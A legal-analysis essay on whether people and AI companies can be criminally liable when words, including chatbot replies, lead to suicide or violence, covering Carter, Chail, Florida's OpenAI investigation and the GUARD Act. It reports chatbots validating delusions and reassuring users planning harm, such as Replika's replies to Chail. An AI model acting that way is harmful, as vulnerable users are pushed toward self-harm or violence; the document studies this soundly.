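Carter gave up her right to a jury, so a judge decided the case in 2017. He found that her conduct from 30 June to 12 July was reckless but did not cause Roy's death. During that time Roy had researched and prepared the attempt, chosen the place and begun. The judge described this as a chain of "self-causation", which Roy broke when he got out of his truck. When Carter told him to return, knowing the danger and how frightened he was, she started a new chain. The judge also found that her failure to help him afterwards was a cause of his death.

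The judge drew a fine distinction within one relationship, treating the weeks of messages as evidence of what Carter knew about Roy's fears and why he might obey her, but not as the legal cause of his death. The judge also thought it irrelevant that Roy might have tried again on another day. A person who brings about a death today has caused it even if the victim might have died next month.

The distinction is reasonable because Roy had made himself safe by getting out, as he had after earlier attempts, so there was strong evidence that he would have survived the evening without the instruction. No single message from the previous weeks had such a clear effect, but it is hard to believe that together they contributed nothing. If Carter had spent those weeks encouraging him to see a doctor, he might not have made the attempt at all. The judge's finding is easier to accept as a conclusion about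 what the prosecution could prove than as an explanation of why Roy died.

#### The overpowered will

Carter appealed, partly because the trial judge had never expressly found that she coerced Roy. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court replied that the judge's finding on causation included coercion, "in the sense of overpowering the victim's will". It cited Roy's mental illness, his weakened state, his dependence on Carter and her constant pressure. The court had no doubt that she was reckless. Causation was the difficult issue, and the court called it "an incredibly complex inquiry" in cases of suicide.

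The court's account of coercion is the weakest part of its decision in Commonwealth v. Carter. Coercion usually involves a threat, so that the victim does something to avoid something worse. Carter gave Conrad Roy an order, and the court inferred from his obedience and his condition that he could not resist it. Yet early that morning she had urged him to act at once, and he had gone back to sleep. It is plausible that he could no longer resist by the evening, because he was frightened and in the middle of an attempt, but a court needs some evidence of this besides his obedience. Otherwise, it could treat any successful persuasion as coercion.

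*The Puzzle of Inciting Suicide* raises a different objection. If Carter killed Roy and wanted him to die, her crime was arguably closer to murder than manslaughter. The judge required her to serve only 15 months, which suggests some unease about treating her words as an ordinary killing.

#### The confession

The finding that Carter told Roy to get back in rests on her own message to her friend. Massachusetts does not allow a conviction based solely on a confession made outside court, but the extra evidence only has to show that the crime was real. In a homicide case, evidence that the victim is dead can be enough.

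That rule works better for a stabbing, where the body is evidence of a crime, than for a suicide, which can happen without anyone committing one. Here the confession was the only direct evidence of the instruction that made the suicide manslaughter.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had evidence beyond the death itself. Carter had encouraged Roy in hundreds of messages, phone records put them in contact during the attempt, and Roy's getting out of the truck fitted his past behaviour. But there was reason to doubt Carter's later message about her part in his death. Two days before he died, she had told friends that he was missing while she was in touch with him. Prosecutors used this lie to show that she wanted attention, and the same motive might have led her to exaggerate in the later message. That message, unlike the lie, incriminated her, and the judge was entitled to believe it,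 even though a great deal depended on this one text.

A chatbot company would normally have a complete transcript, so this problem would mostly disappear. A court could see when the user said he had stopped, what the chatbot replied and how long he waited before writing again. But it could not see whether he had made up his mind before the reply appeared.

#### Free speech

The Massachusetts court held that the First Amendment did not protect Carter's words because they were integral to criminal conduct. Manslaughter law applies to anyone who recklessly causes a death, whether by words or other means. The justices added that the conviction would also survive strict scrutiny because it punished only pressure that overpowered a person's will to live and led to his death. Their ruling did not cover general discussion of suicide or conversations in which a doctor or relative supports a terminally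 ill adult.

The first part of this reasoning looks circular. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that the exception covers speech that helps bring about some other crime, not speech that is itself the entire crime charged. Roy committed no crime, and Carter was punished for conduct that consisted almost entirely of words. Although manslaughter law may not mention speech, it applied to Carter because of what she told Roy.

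The argument from strict scrutiny is better. The Minnesota court in *Melchert-Dinkel* struck down a ban on encouraging suicide because it covered speech with no direct link to a death. In *Carter*, the causation requirement supplied that link and kept the restriction narrow. An American legislature that punished encouragement whether or not anybody died would lose much of this defence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Carter's case in 2020, so the decision is binding only in Massachusetts.

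### Incitement that need not cause anything

International criminal law allows a conviction for inciting genocide without proof of causation. In *Nahimana* (2007), the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for Rwanda considered a case about a radio station and a newspaper that had spread hatred of the Tutsi minority around the time of the 1994 genocide. The chamber held that direct and public incitement to commit genocide is an inchoate offence, so a speaker who intends genocide and directly calls for it in public is guilty even if nobody acts on the call.

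The tribunal could also convict people of instigating genocide, meaning that they prompted others to commit it, but only with proof that their words contributed substantially to actual crimes. Hassan Ngeze, who edited the newspaper, was convicted of both incitement and instigation. The judges upheld his conviction for incitement over articles published in 1994, but reversed his conviction for instigating genocide through the paper because the evidence did not show that those articles had contributed significantly to the killings.

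The judges treated the radio station similarly. They accepted that broadcasts made after the genocide began on 6 April had contributed to killings, but were not satisfied that earlier ones had. They reasoned that the longer the gap between a broadcast and a killing, the more likely it was that something else had caused the killing. The trial judge in *Carter* had the same difficulty with the weeks of messages before Roy's last evening.

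This offence would not cover version C of the attack parallel, because the conversation is private and the target is one colleague. But it shows why a legislature might choose an inchoate offence for dangerous speech. Years of hateful broadcasts may do enormous harm even though nobody can trace a particular killing to a particular programme.

### Causing harm to a population

The same problem arises with a chatbot that has millions of users. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people come to some serious harm in a year if they do not use the chatbot, and 12 in every 100,000 do if they use it. Among 10 million users, the chatbot would cause 200 extra cases a year, raising the total from 1,000 to 1,200.

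Now suppose that one of the 1,200 families sues. Nothing distinguishes the 200 extra cases from the 1,000 that would have happened anyway, so the chance that the system caused this one is 200 in 1,200, or about 17%. The general formula uses the relative risk, RR, which is the rate of harm with the system divided by the rate without it:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Here RR is 12/10, or 1.2, so the formula gives 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. The formula works because, of every RR cases among users, one would have occurred anyway and the other RR − 1 are extra.

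It depends on several assumptions:

- **The groups are comparable.** Lonely or depressed people may be more likely to use the chatbot, in which case some of the difference existed before they opened it.
- **The difference is not due to chance.** For harms this rare, an experiment would need about 4.3 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 12 per 100,000.
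- **The system prevents no cases.** If it prevents 300 and causes 500, the total still rises by 200. But the system has then caused 500 of the 1,200 cases, or 42%.
- **It does not merely bring harm forward.** If a user would have died in November but dies in March because of the chatbot, the yearly total stays the same. The judge in *Carter* would have counted that death as caused.
- **Nothing more is known about the victim.** Evidence about an individual conversation can raise or lower the figure considerably.

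The formula gives 50% when the relative risk is 2, so a relative risk above 2 meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". Some American courts have used this as a test for claims that rest on population studies. In a 1995 case about Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, a federal appeals court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Other courts treat the figure as a guide, partly because of the assumptions above. Criminal courts do not put a number on reasonable doubt, but a probability of 95% would require a relative risk of 20.

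A strict cut-off produces odd results. With a relative risk of 1.2, the company could win all 1,200 cases even though it caused 200 of them. With a relative risk of 2.1, it could lose all 2,100 cases even though 1,000 would have happened anyway. In the first example, paying each family 17% of its loss would make the company's total bill about right, but it would give 200 families too little and pay 1,000 others for harm the company did not cause.

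Transcripts may help by dividing the users into groups. Suppose that all the extra cases occur among 200,000 users whom the chatbot urged to go ahead with a plan. These people were already at greater risk than the average user, so 100 of them would have come to harm anyway:

| Users | Number | Cases without the urging | Cases with it | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
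| Urged to go ahead | 200,000 | 100 | 300 | 3 | 67% |
| Everyone else | 9,800,000 | 900 | 900 | 1 | 0% |
| All users | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 | 17% |

A family whose relative was in the first group would now meet the civil standard, while the other families would have no claim. These figures would be hard to obtain, because the first group should be compared with people who described similar plans and received a better reply, and no researcher could ethically tell a chatbot to encourage half of the people with such plans to go ahead.

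Statistics of this kind establish only factual causation. Even a relative risk of 3 would not satisfy an English criminal court if each user had made a free and informed choice. The intervening act rule is consistent with such statistics, because Williams accepted that urging can make an act much more likely. The rule determines who should be held responsible for a death, whereas an evaluator should count every extra case, including those that a criminal court would attribute to the victims' own choices.

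### Causation in version C

Suppose that a human acquaintance urged the man on, as in version C, and that he then killed himself.

Under *Kennedy*, the acquaintance probably did not legally cause the death if the man was an informed adult of sound mind. It would not matter that the urging was forceful or that it worked. To convict the acquaintance of manslaughter rather than just encouraging suicide, the prosecution would have to show that an exception applied, most likely that the man was too vulnerable for his choice to count as free. *Wallace* would add little, since the acquaintance did not cause him to lose his job or his sleep.

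*Carter* might not support a manslaughter conviction in version C, even though Roy had doubts and Carter told him to continue. Roy had also expressed doubts in the weeks before he died, and Carter had answered them with more pressure, but the trial judge did not find that those exchanges caused his death. If the man in version C is merely having second thoughts one evening, his conversation resembles those earlier exchanges, and the same judge might well have found the acquaintance reckless but not the cause of death.

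Version C would come close to *Carter* if the man had also begun an attempt, stopped and told the acquaintance, and then resumed because of the reply. Even then, a court would have to find that the reply overpowered his will. Weeks of nightly conversation would help prove this if they showed that he had come to rely on the acquaintance and usually did what the acquaintance told him to do.

In the parallel attack case, the man's free decision to attack his colleague would ordinarily break the chain of causation too. This matters little if a human acquaintance wrote the messages, because the acquaintance could be an accomplice. It matters much more if a chatbot wrote them, because a prosecutor who charged the developer's managers with reckless manslaughter would have to argue that the attack did not break the chain.

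*Carter* also suggests a harder version of the test in which a user changes his mind. In this version, the user has already put himself in danger, then steps back from it and tells the system. Failures here should count as especially serious because the user is out of danger when the system replies. But a developer that tested only this moment would miss how conversations in the preceding weeks may have helped bring him to it.

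## The vulnerability of the listener

If a human acquaintance urged on the man in version C and he died, a manslaughter case would probably depend on whether he was too vulnerable for his choice to count as free. His vulnerability would also affect how much harm the acquaintance was responsible for, what a court could infer about the acquaintance's knowledge, and how serious the offence was. These questions need different evidence. For instance, an illness that the man kept secret may have made his choice less free, but it isn't evidence that anyone knew of the danger.

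### What vulnerability changes

In 1974, Robert Blaue stabbed an 18-year-old woman four times after she refused to have sex with him. She was a Jehovah's Witness, and in hospital she refused a blood transfusion because of her faith, knowing she would die without it. The prosecution accepted that a transfusion would have saved her. In *R v Blaue* (1975), his lawyers argued that her refusal broke the chain of causation, but the Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction. It held that an attacker takes his victim as he finds her, and *Regina v Blaue*, a summary of the case, notes that this includes her beliefs as well as her body.

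The decision seems to conflict with *Kennedy*, because the woman's refusal was deliberate and informed. The best explanation is that her refusal did not introduce a new cause of death. The stab wound was still killing her, and she declined treatment that might have saved her. A man who ends his own life after reading a message does introduce a new cause, so *Blaue* would not make the sender responsible for his death. The rule also applies only to somebody who has already done wrong. It makes Blaue responsible for the full consequences of a stabbing, but it would not make a harmless remark a crime just because the listener was fragile.

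Loneliness alone may not make a person's choice unfree in law. The Court of Appeal's *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026) describes Peter Farquhar as a lonely man whose craving for affection Field exploited for years. In 2021 an earlier panel had upheld Field's murder conviction partly because Farquhar thought he was drinking with someone who loved him and would look after him. The 2026 judges disagreed. A lonely adult who trusts a false companion can still make a free choice in law if he understands what he is doing. The same would presumably apply to an adult who believes that a companion chatbot loves him.

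A listener's vulnerability can also prove what a speaker knew, but only if the speaker was aware of it. Prosecutors used it this way against Tyler Webb, who met a woman in a mental health forum and encouraged her to harm herself.

Finally, vulnerability can make an offence more serious. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Policy for prosecutors in respect of cases of encouraging or assisting suicide* (2010), prosecution is more likely if the victim was under 18, lacked the mental capacity to reach an informed decision, or had not sought the encouragement. It is also more likely if the suspect was a doctor, nurse or other carer and the victim was in their care. The absence of one of these factors, such as when the victim was an adult, does not count against prosecution.

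The service later wrote similar guidance on "mercy killings". According to the CPS's *Consultation on public interest guidance for suicide pact and 'mercy killing' type cases*, it added two points after hearing from the public. Vulnerable people may be easier to persuade that they are a burden, and prosecutors should consider whether the suspect influenced the victim not to seek treatment or care. Both points are useful for testing chatbots. A reply that discourages a user from seeing his doctor may do as much damage as one that praises his plan to kill himself, even if the reply never mentions suicide.

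### Abusers whose partners killed themselves

English prosecutors first tried to convict an abuser of manslaughter over his wife's suicide in a case usually called *Dhaliwal*, reported in the Court of Appeal as *R v D* (2006). The wife killed herself in 2005 after years of mainly psychological abuse. Her husband had struck her on the forehead on the evening of her suicide.

The prosecution needed an underlying crime that had caused her death. It could have relied on the blow, but chose the psychological harm she had suffered over the years, so it had to show that this was "bodily harm" under an Act of 1861. Courts had already held that a recognised psychiatric illness counts, even if the defendant caused it only with silent phone calls, but that fear and distress do not. One psychiatrist diagnosed the woman with a depressive disorder, but a second psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist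 could not identify an illness. The prosecution conceded that no jury could be sure she had one, and the judges refused to treat psychological injury without an illness as bodily harm. The husband was therefore acquitted without a full trial.

The judges left open a different route, saying that unlawful violence against someone with "a fragile and vulnerable personality" could arguably be manslaughter if it was a material cause of her suicide. The victim's existing fragility would not need a diagnosis, because the requirement of a recognised illness applies only to an injury that the prosecution says the defendant inflicted.

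This distinction could matter if a chatbot's messages made a healthy user psychotic. The psychosis might itself be bodily harm, even if the user hurt nobody. A prosecutor would still have to find a person with the necessary state of mind.

Edwards, in *Domestic abuse-induced suicide*, surveys the later prosecutions, and the results are mixed:

| Defendant | Result |
|---|---|
| Nicholas Allen, England, 2017 | Pleaded guilty to manslaughter |
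| Ryan Wellings, England, 2025 | Acquitted of manslaughter, convicted of assault and of controlling or coercive behaviour |
| Lee Milne, Scotland, 2026 | Convicted of culpable homicide, the Scottish equivalent of manslaughter, and of domestic abuse |
| Christopher Trybus, England, 2026 | Acquitted of all charges |

In March 2026, the Metropolitan Police announced a charge against Seyhan Assaf in *Man charged with manslaughter after woman's death linked to domestic abuse*. He denies the charge.

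Both sides can use a victim's history. Vera Baird's *Manslaughter by suicide* reports that a psychiatrist in Allen's case described the victim's state of mind as "substantially abnormal" and saw a clear link between the abuse, her hopelessness and her death. In Wellings's trial, the defence pointed out that Kiena Dawes had attempted suicide before she met him, according to the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ response to the verdict in the trial of Ryan Wellings*. Her history could not excuse him if his abuse contributed significantly to her death, but it could make a jury less sure that it had. A chatbot company can make the same argument about a user who was already suicidal.

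Milne's wife, Kimberly, had also had difficulties before she met him. In the Judiciary of Scotland's *Sentencing Statements* (2026), Lady Drummond acknowledged this but, in line with the verdict, held him responsible for her death. He had known that Kimberly was in distress that day and had responded with more abuse. Cameras recorded part of the abuse, according to *Domestic abuser who caused death of wife sentenced following landmark prosecution*, an announcement by Scotland's prosecution service, COPFS. A recording of her last hours probably helped convince the jury. Chat logs could provide similar evidence, though Milne also committed serious violence, which a chatbot cannot do.

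Trials like these are rare. Edwards reports that a national project recorded 150 suspected suicides after abuse by a partner in England and Wales in 2025. Over five years, only 17 such deaths led to any charge for domestic abuse. Two men who had told their partners to kill themselves pleaded guilty to controlling or coercive behaviour, for which the prosecution does not have to prove what caused the death.

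### R v Chail

Jaswant Singh Chail was 19 when police arrested him at Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He had told Sarai, his Replika companion chatbot, that he meant to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act 1842. Mr Justice Hilliard's sentencing remarks in *Rex and Jaswant Singh Chail* (2023) describe Chail's conversations with the chatbot in detail.

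Chail had made the plan in early 2021 and bought the crossbow on 9 November. He did not create Sarai until 2 December, so the chatbot cannot have given him the idea. It could still have strengthened his decision. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, it said it did not think so. When he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him. On Christmas Eve he wrote that he would die the next day. It replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

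Three psychiatrists examined him. Dr Brown thought that his loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Professor Blackwood, the prosecution's expert, did not think he was psychotic, but agreed that the chatbot's supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions. Dr Hafferty thought he had gradually lost contact with reality.

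Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by the day of the offences. Chail had believed that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot and would join it after death. Hilliard treated these beliefs mainly as evidence of illness. He did not find that the chatbot had caused the offences, and he did not treat its encouragement as a reason to reduce the sentence.

Chail's responsibility was "still significant", because he had thought of killing the Queen and begun to prepare for it before he became ill. Hilliard took about a sixth off each sentence for mental disorder and made further reductions, mainly for the guilty pleas. The total was nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital. Two people can be guilty of the same crime, and an illness that reduces one person's guilt may increase the guilt of someone who knowingly exploits it. Chail's sentencing therefore doesn't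 show how responsible a human in Sarai's place would have been.

The chatbot also seems to have helped stop the attack. On 11 December it had told Chail that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, and Hilliard accepted that he gave up his plan because of it. An evaluator who averaged the month's replies into one score would have missed both the reassurance about bringing the attack forward and the sentence that later helped end it.

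### How many users are in distress

OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It worked with clinicians to define signs of distress and then estimated how often they appeared in users' conversations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives these approximate numbers:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
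|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One user may appear in more than one row. The figures are based on what people wrote, not on medical diagnoses, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are difficult to measure. They omit people who hide their distress and probably include some whom the system misread.

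The figures also do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. In government surveys, about 5% of American adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year. The survey figure is much higher than 0.15%, but it covers a whole year and includes thoughts that people never typed into a chatbot.

Anthropic's figures from January 2026 come from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma and colleagues used an automated system to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe signs of vulnerability in roughly one in 300. This does not mean that Claude's users are in more distress than ChatGPT's, because the researchers counted conversations instead of weekly users and defined vulnerability much more broadly than suicidal planning.

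### Delusions that chatbots reinforce

*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot supported the belief and reassured her that she was not crazy. But she had also been sleeping very little and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. The logs are good evidence that the chatbot reinforced her delusion, but much weaker evidence that the chatbot started it.

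Danish researchers led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. Their results, published in 2026, identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. The count is a minimum and does not give a rate, because staff had no routine reason to ask patients about chatbots or record the answers. The search also could not show what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot. Some records described benefits, such as relief from loneliness.

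Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can send the same messages to several systems. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations in which a user becomes more and more delusional. In 51 of the 128 runs, the model never suggested help or tried to make the user safer. The models did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion or the danger. Newer models may do better. The results also measure how models tend to respond, not how much their responses persuade users.

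### Which listener to assume

An evaluator could judge a reply by its likely effect on an average adult, on an average member of a vulnerable group, or on the actual user. European consumer law makes a similar choice in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Courts normally consider how a sales practice would affect the average consumer. They consider the average member of a specific group instead if the group is identifiable and especially vulnerable, for example because of age or illness, and the trader could have foreseen that the practice was likely to distort only that group's decisions.

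The average adult is a poor standard for judging rare but severe harms. Suppose a certain kind of reply has no effect on most users but raises the risk of serious harm by ten percentage points among the 0.15% who are planning suicide. The average increase across all users would be 0.015 percentage points, which almost any study would miss, but it would mean 1,500 extra cases of serious harm among 10 million users.

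Using the actual user as the standard is more accurate, but it is fair only if the system has some way of getting information about that user, and it is impossible before release, when there are no users. Developers know that a product with millions of users will reach people who are suicidal, psychotic or very young, so they can test it with realistic profiles of each. It is therefore best to assume an average member of a vulnerable group during testing, then switch to the actual user once a conversation has revealed something about them. The EU's ban on AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities covers both individuals and groups.

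Children are a special case because their age matters whether or not they seem distressed. A chatbot may not be able to tell a child from an adult by what the user writes, which is one reason the GUARD Act would require age checks.

### When a conversation gives notice

Chail's case suggests that notice should depend on what a user discloses rather than on a diagnosis. Three psychiatrists who had interviewed him could not agree on whether he had been psychotic, and Blackwood saw very little sign of psychosis in the chat, so a chatbot could hardly have been expected to recognise it. But Chail told the chatbot that he was an assassin, that he wanted to die and that his purpose was to kill the Queen. Even someone without psychiatric training could see from those messages that reassuring him was dangerous.

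The English offence of controlling or coercive behaviour, in section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, has a suitable test. A person ought to know what a reasonable person "in possession of the same information" would know. The offence applies only between partners and relatives, so a chatbot company could not commit it. The test still works as a standard for evaluation, because a transcript shows what information the system had.

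Someone who has been warned of one danger may also have been warned of related ones. Solicitors Journal's *R v Sheikh* reports a 2026 case about four people who had caused or allowed serious harm to a vulnerable relative. The Court of Appeal had quashed their convictions because the harm was too different from an earlier injury that should have warned them. The UK Supreme Court found this reasoning too narrow and restored the convictions. By analogy, a user who tells an AI system that he cuts himself has given it some warning that he may attempt suicide, even if he has never mentioned suicide.

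Warnings can also go out of date. The Crown Prosecution Service's policy requires evidence of a victim's settled wish to be recent enough to show that the wish still existed. A warning of danger should count for longer, because ignoring a real one is much worse than being careful for too long. Companies also design many chatbots to remember personal details between conversations, and it is hard to excuse such a chatbot for losing track of a user's statement three weeks earlier that he planned to die.

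Automatic detection is hard mainly because the people to be detected are rare. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90% of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million weekly users, 1,500 would show such signs, and the detector would flag 1,350 of them. It would also flag 9,985 other people, so only about 12% of its warnings would be correct.

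Whether that is good enough depends on what the company does when a user is flagged. Nearly 10,000 false alarms do little harm if the chatbot asks each user how he is and mentions a crisis line, but they would be intolerable if the company called the police each time. Clear statements like Chail's are also much easier to detect than hints, so a developer has less excuse for missing them. Even a developer whose detector misses an individual user may have notice of the general danger. After October 2025, for example, OpenAI could not claim that it had never expected suicidal people to use ChatGPT.

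### The cost to everyone else

The usual objection to protecting the most fragile users is that it makes the product worse for everyone else. A chatbot that treats every reader as suicidal cannot help a student discuss Hume's essay on suicide or a novelist write a suicide scene. Such caution can also insult people with mental illnesses, most of whom can make their own decisions. The mercy killing consultation produced a similar disagreement. Some people wanted stronger protection for disabled people, while others feared that stricter rules would discriminate against those who could not end their lives without help.

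The objection is much stronger against refusing information than against banning encouragement. Almost nobody loses anything if a chatbot never praises a real suicide plan (version B) or urges a user to die (version C). Developers can therefore assume the most vulnerable listener in both cases, without having to detect who is vulnerable. Refusing the factual question in version A would deprive more people, because many ask such questions for ordinary reasons. For those questions, the chatbot should assume the user is an ordinary adult until the conversation suggests otherwise. The man in version A has already described a plan, so the chatbot can withhold the answer from him and still give it to the student or the novelist.

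Even then, the chatbot should withhold only the dangerous detail and keep talking. If mentioning suicide ends the conversation, users will learn not to mention it. The chatbot would lose its clearest warning, and some of those users might have told nobody else.

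## Holding the developer responsible

No court can fine or imprison a chatbot that praises a suicide plan, so the law has to hold the company behind it responsible. To do that, a court must treat the chatbot's words as the company's and find that the company had whatever knowledge or intention the offence requires. Since a company has no mind of its own, the court must attribute to it what the people who work there knew or intended.

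### Whose words and whose knowledge

Civil courts can fairly easily attribute a chatbot's words to a company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man asked the airline's chatbot about discounted bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the discount after flying. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the chatbot was part of its website. California now bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

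Knowledge is harder to establish, and criminal law is stricter about it. Under the US federal rule of employer liability, *respondeat superior*, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee, even a fairly junior one, commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. But a chatbot is not an employee, so the prosecution still has to find a human being who committed the crime.

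Some federal courts let a jury treat a company's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. An appeals court allowed this in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, which had failed to report a customer's repeated cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each made by presenting several smaller cheques at once.

Suppose a tester at an AI company knows that the chatbot urges users to go ahead in 1.5% of runs of version C, and a product manager knows that 10,000 users a month express similar doubts. Neither knows that the chatbot will urge about 150 users a month to go ahead, but on this approach the company does. Courts have been much warier of finding an intention by combining what several innocent employees knew or thought. Recklessness is somewhere in between, since no single employee here has seen the whole risk.

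English law used to be far narrower about whose fault counted as the company's. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a Tesco shop ran out of washing powder at an advertised discount and put full-price packs on the shelf. Tesco escaped conviction because the shop manager, who should have checked, was not senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind". In a large company, the few people senior enough to count seldom knew what had gone wrong.

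In 2023 Parliament made companies liable for economic crimes committed by their senior managers. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced that rule with one that covers every kind of offence. Since 29 June 2026, an organisation commits any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to manage it. This would probably include the executive who approves new releases, but not the engineer who ran the tests.

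The rule makes a company liable for the crimes of more people, but one of those people must still commit the whole crime. A company is guilty of encouraging suicide only if a senior manager intended to encourage it, which is no more likely than before. The rule also gives managers a reason not to ask what the testers found. When the conduct takes place entirely abroad, the company is guilty only if it would have committed the offence by doing the same things itself. Most managers of American developers work in America, so a court might first have to decide whether sending replies to British users counts as conduct in the UK.

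Corporate manslaughter fits an AI company better because it does not depend on one guilty individual. Under a 2007 Act, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care, and if senior management played a substantial part in the breach. The offence does not require intent, but the prosecution would have to prove causation, which is difficult after *Kennedy* when an informed adult takes his own life.

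### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, who faces murder charges over the shooting.

The legal theory is complicity. According to the Florida Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime that is committed or attempted may be a principal, as responsible as the person who carried it out. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

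That comparison leaves out intent. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, a principal must have consciously intended the crime to happen, and must have said something that was meant to encourage, assist or advise the other person and did so. Someone who answers a stranger's questions without knowing that the stranger is planning an attack is not guilty of murder. If ChatGPT were a person, prosecutors would still have to show that this person knew what Ikner was planning and wanted it to happen. Because ChatGPT is not a person, they need someone at OpenAI who had that intent, or a new way of attributing it to the company.

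OpenAI denies responsibility. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) reports that company spokeswoman Kate Waters said ChatGPT had given factual answers, available from many public sources, and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". She added that the company had volunteered information to the police.

OpenAI's account places the conversation in version A of the attack parallel, which can be checked against the chat logs. Even if the account is accurate, a factual answer can still be assistance. OpenAI's point about public sources works better as an argument about effect, because if Ikner could have found the same facts elsewhere in a minute, it is harder to say that the answers helped him commit the crime.

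Prosecutors demanded about two years of OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten others or themselves, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for organisational charts for three dates, including the day of the shooting, and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT. These requests make sense if the aim is to find out who was responsible for what. A policy on threats of violence would show that OpenAI expected some users to make them, but not that anyone knew ChatGPT would help those users. Safety test results and complaints about similar conversations would be better evidence of such knowledge, but neither is on the published list.

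Uthmeier has since filed a civil suit against OpenAI, on 1 June 2026, and proposed a new law, on 8 September. WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) describes the proposal as criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. Espy's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026) reports that the penalties would fall on corporations. The proposal suggests some doubt about whether the existing law on principals is enough. A new offence could not apply to the conduct already under investigation, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

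On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the judge in the civil case for a temporary order stopping OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (Bonifacic, 2026) and *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) both connect the request to the earlier lawsuit. Such an order does not require proof of a crime. But it is an odd match for the alleged wrong, because the conversations in the case were with a model OpenAI had already released, and a halt to new models would leave released ones running.

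*Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that the criminal investigation was still under way when Uthmeier announced his proposal. The investigation is not itself a criminal charge, and the theory behind it has a serious gap because it does not establish intent.

### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would address that gap by changing what a company has to know to be held responsible. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 in late April 2026. Medill (2026), Northwestern University's student news service, summarised it as a ban on AI companions for minors, an age check for chatbot users, and a way to prosecute AI companies for harming children.

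Published summaries contradict one another on what the criminal part covers. Covington, a law firm, refers to "encouraging suicide" and fines of up to $250,000, while The Record and K-12 Dive both give $100,000. Most of the confusion comes from the committee's amendments. Bill Sponsor reproduces the original wording of the offence on violence and self-harm, and GovInfo has the version that the committee reported to the full Senate on 11 May:

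| | As introduced | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| What the company does | Designs, develops or makes available a chatbot | Makes a chatbot publicly available |
| What the chatbot does | "Encourages, promotes, or coerces" | "Solicits, induces, or coerces" |
| Which users | Anyone | Minors |
| Which acts | Suicide, self-injury, imminent violence | The same, plus homicide; the violence must be unlawful |
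| What the company must know | That the chatbot does this, or reckless disregard | The same |
| Maximum fine per offence | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The amended bill therefore drops the word "encourages" and no longer covers conversations with adults. The invented man in version C is an adult, so the offence would not cover his conversation however hard the chatbot urged him. If he were 16, version C would be solicitation. Version B, in which the chatbot praises his plan, would probably fall outside the bill unless a court read "induces" broadly. The bill would not cover version A.

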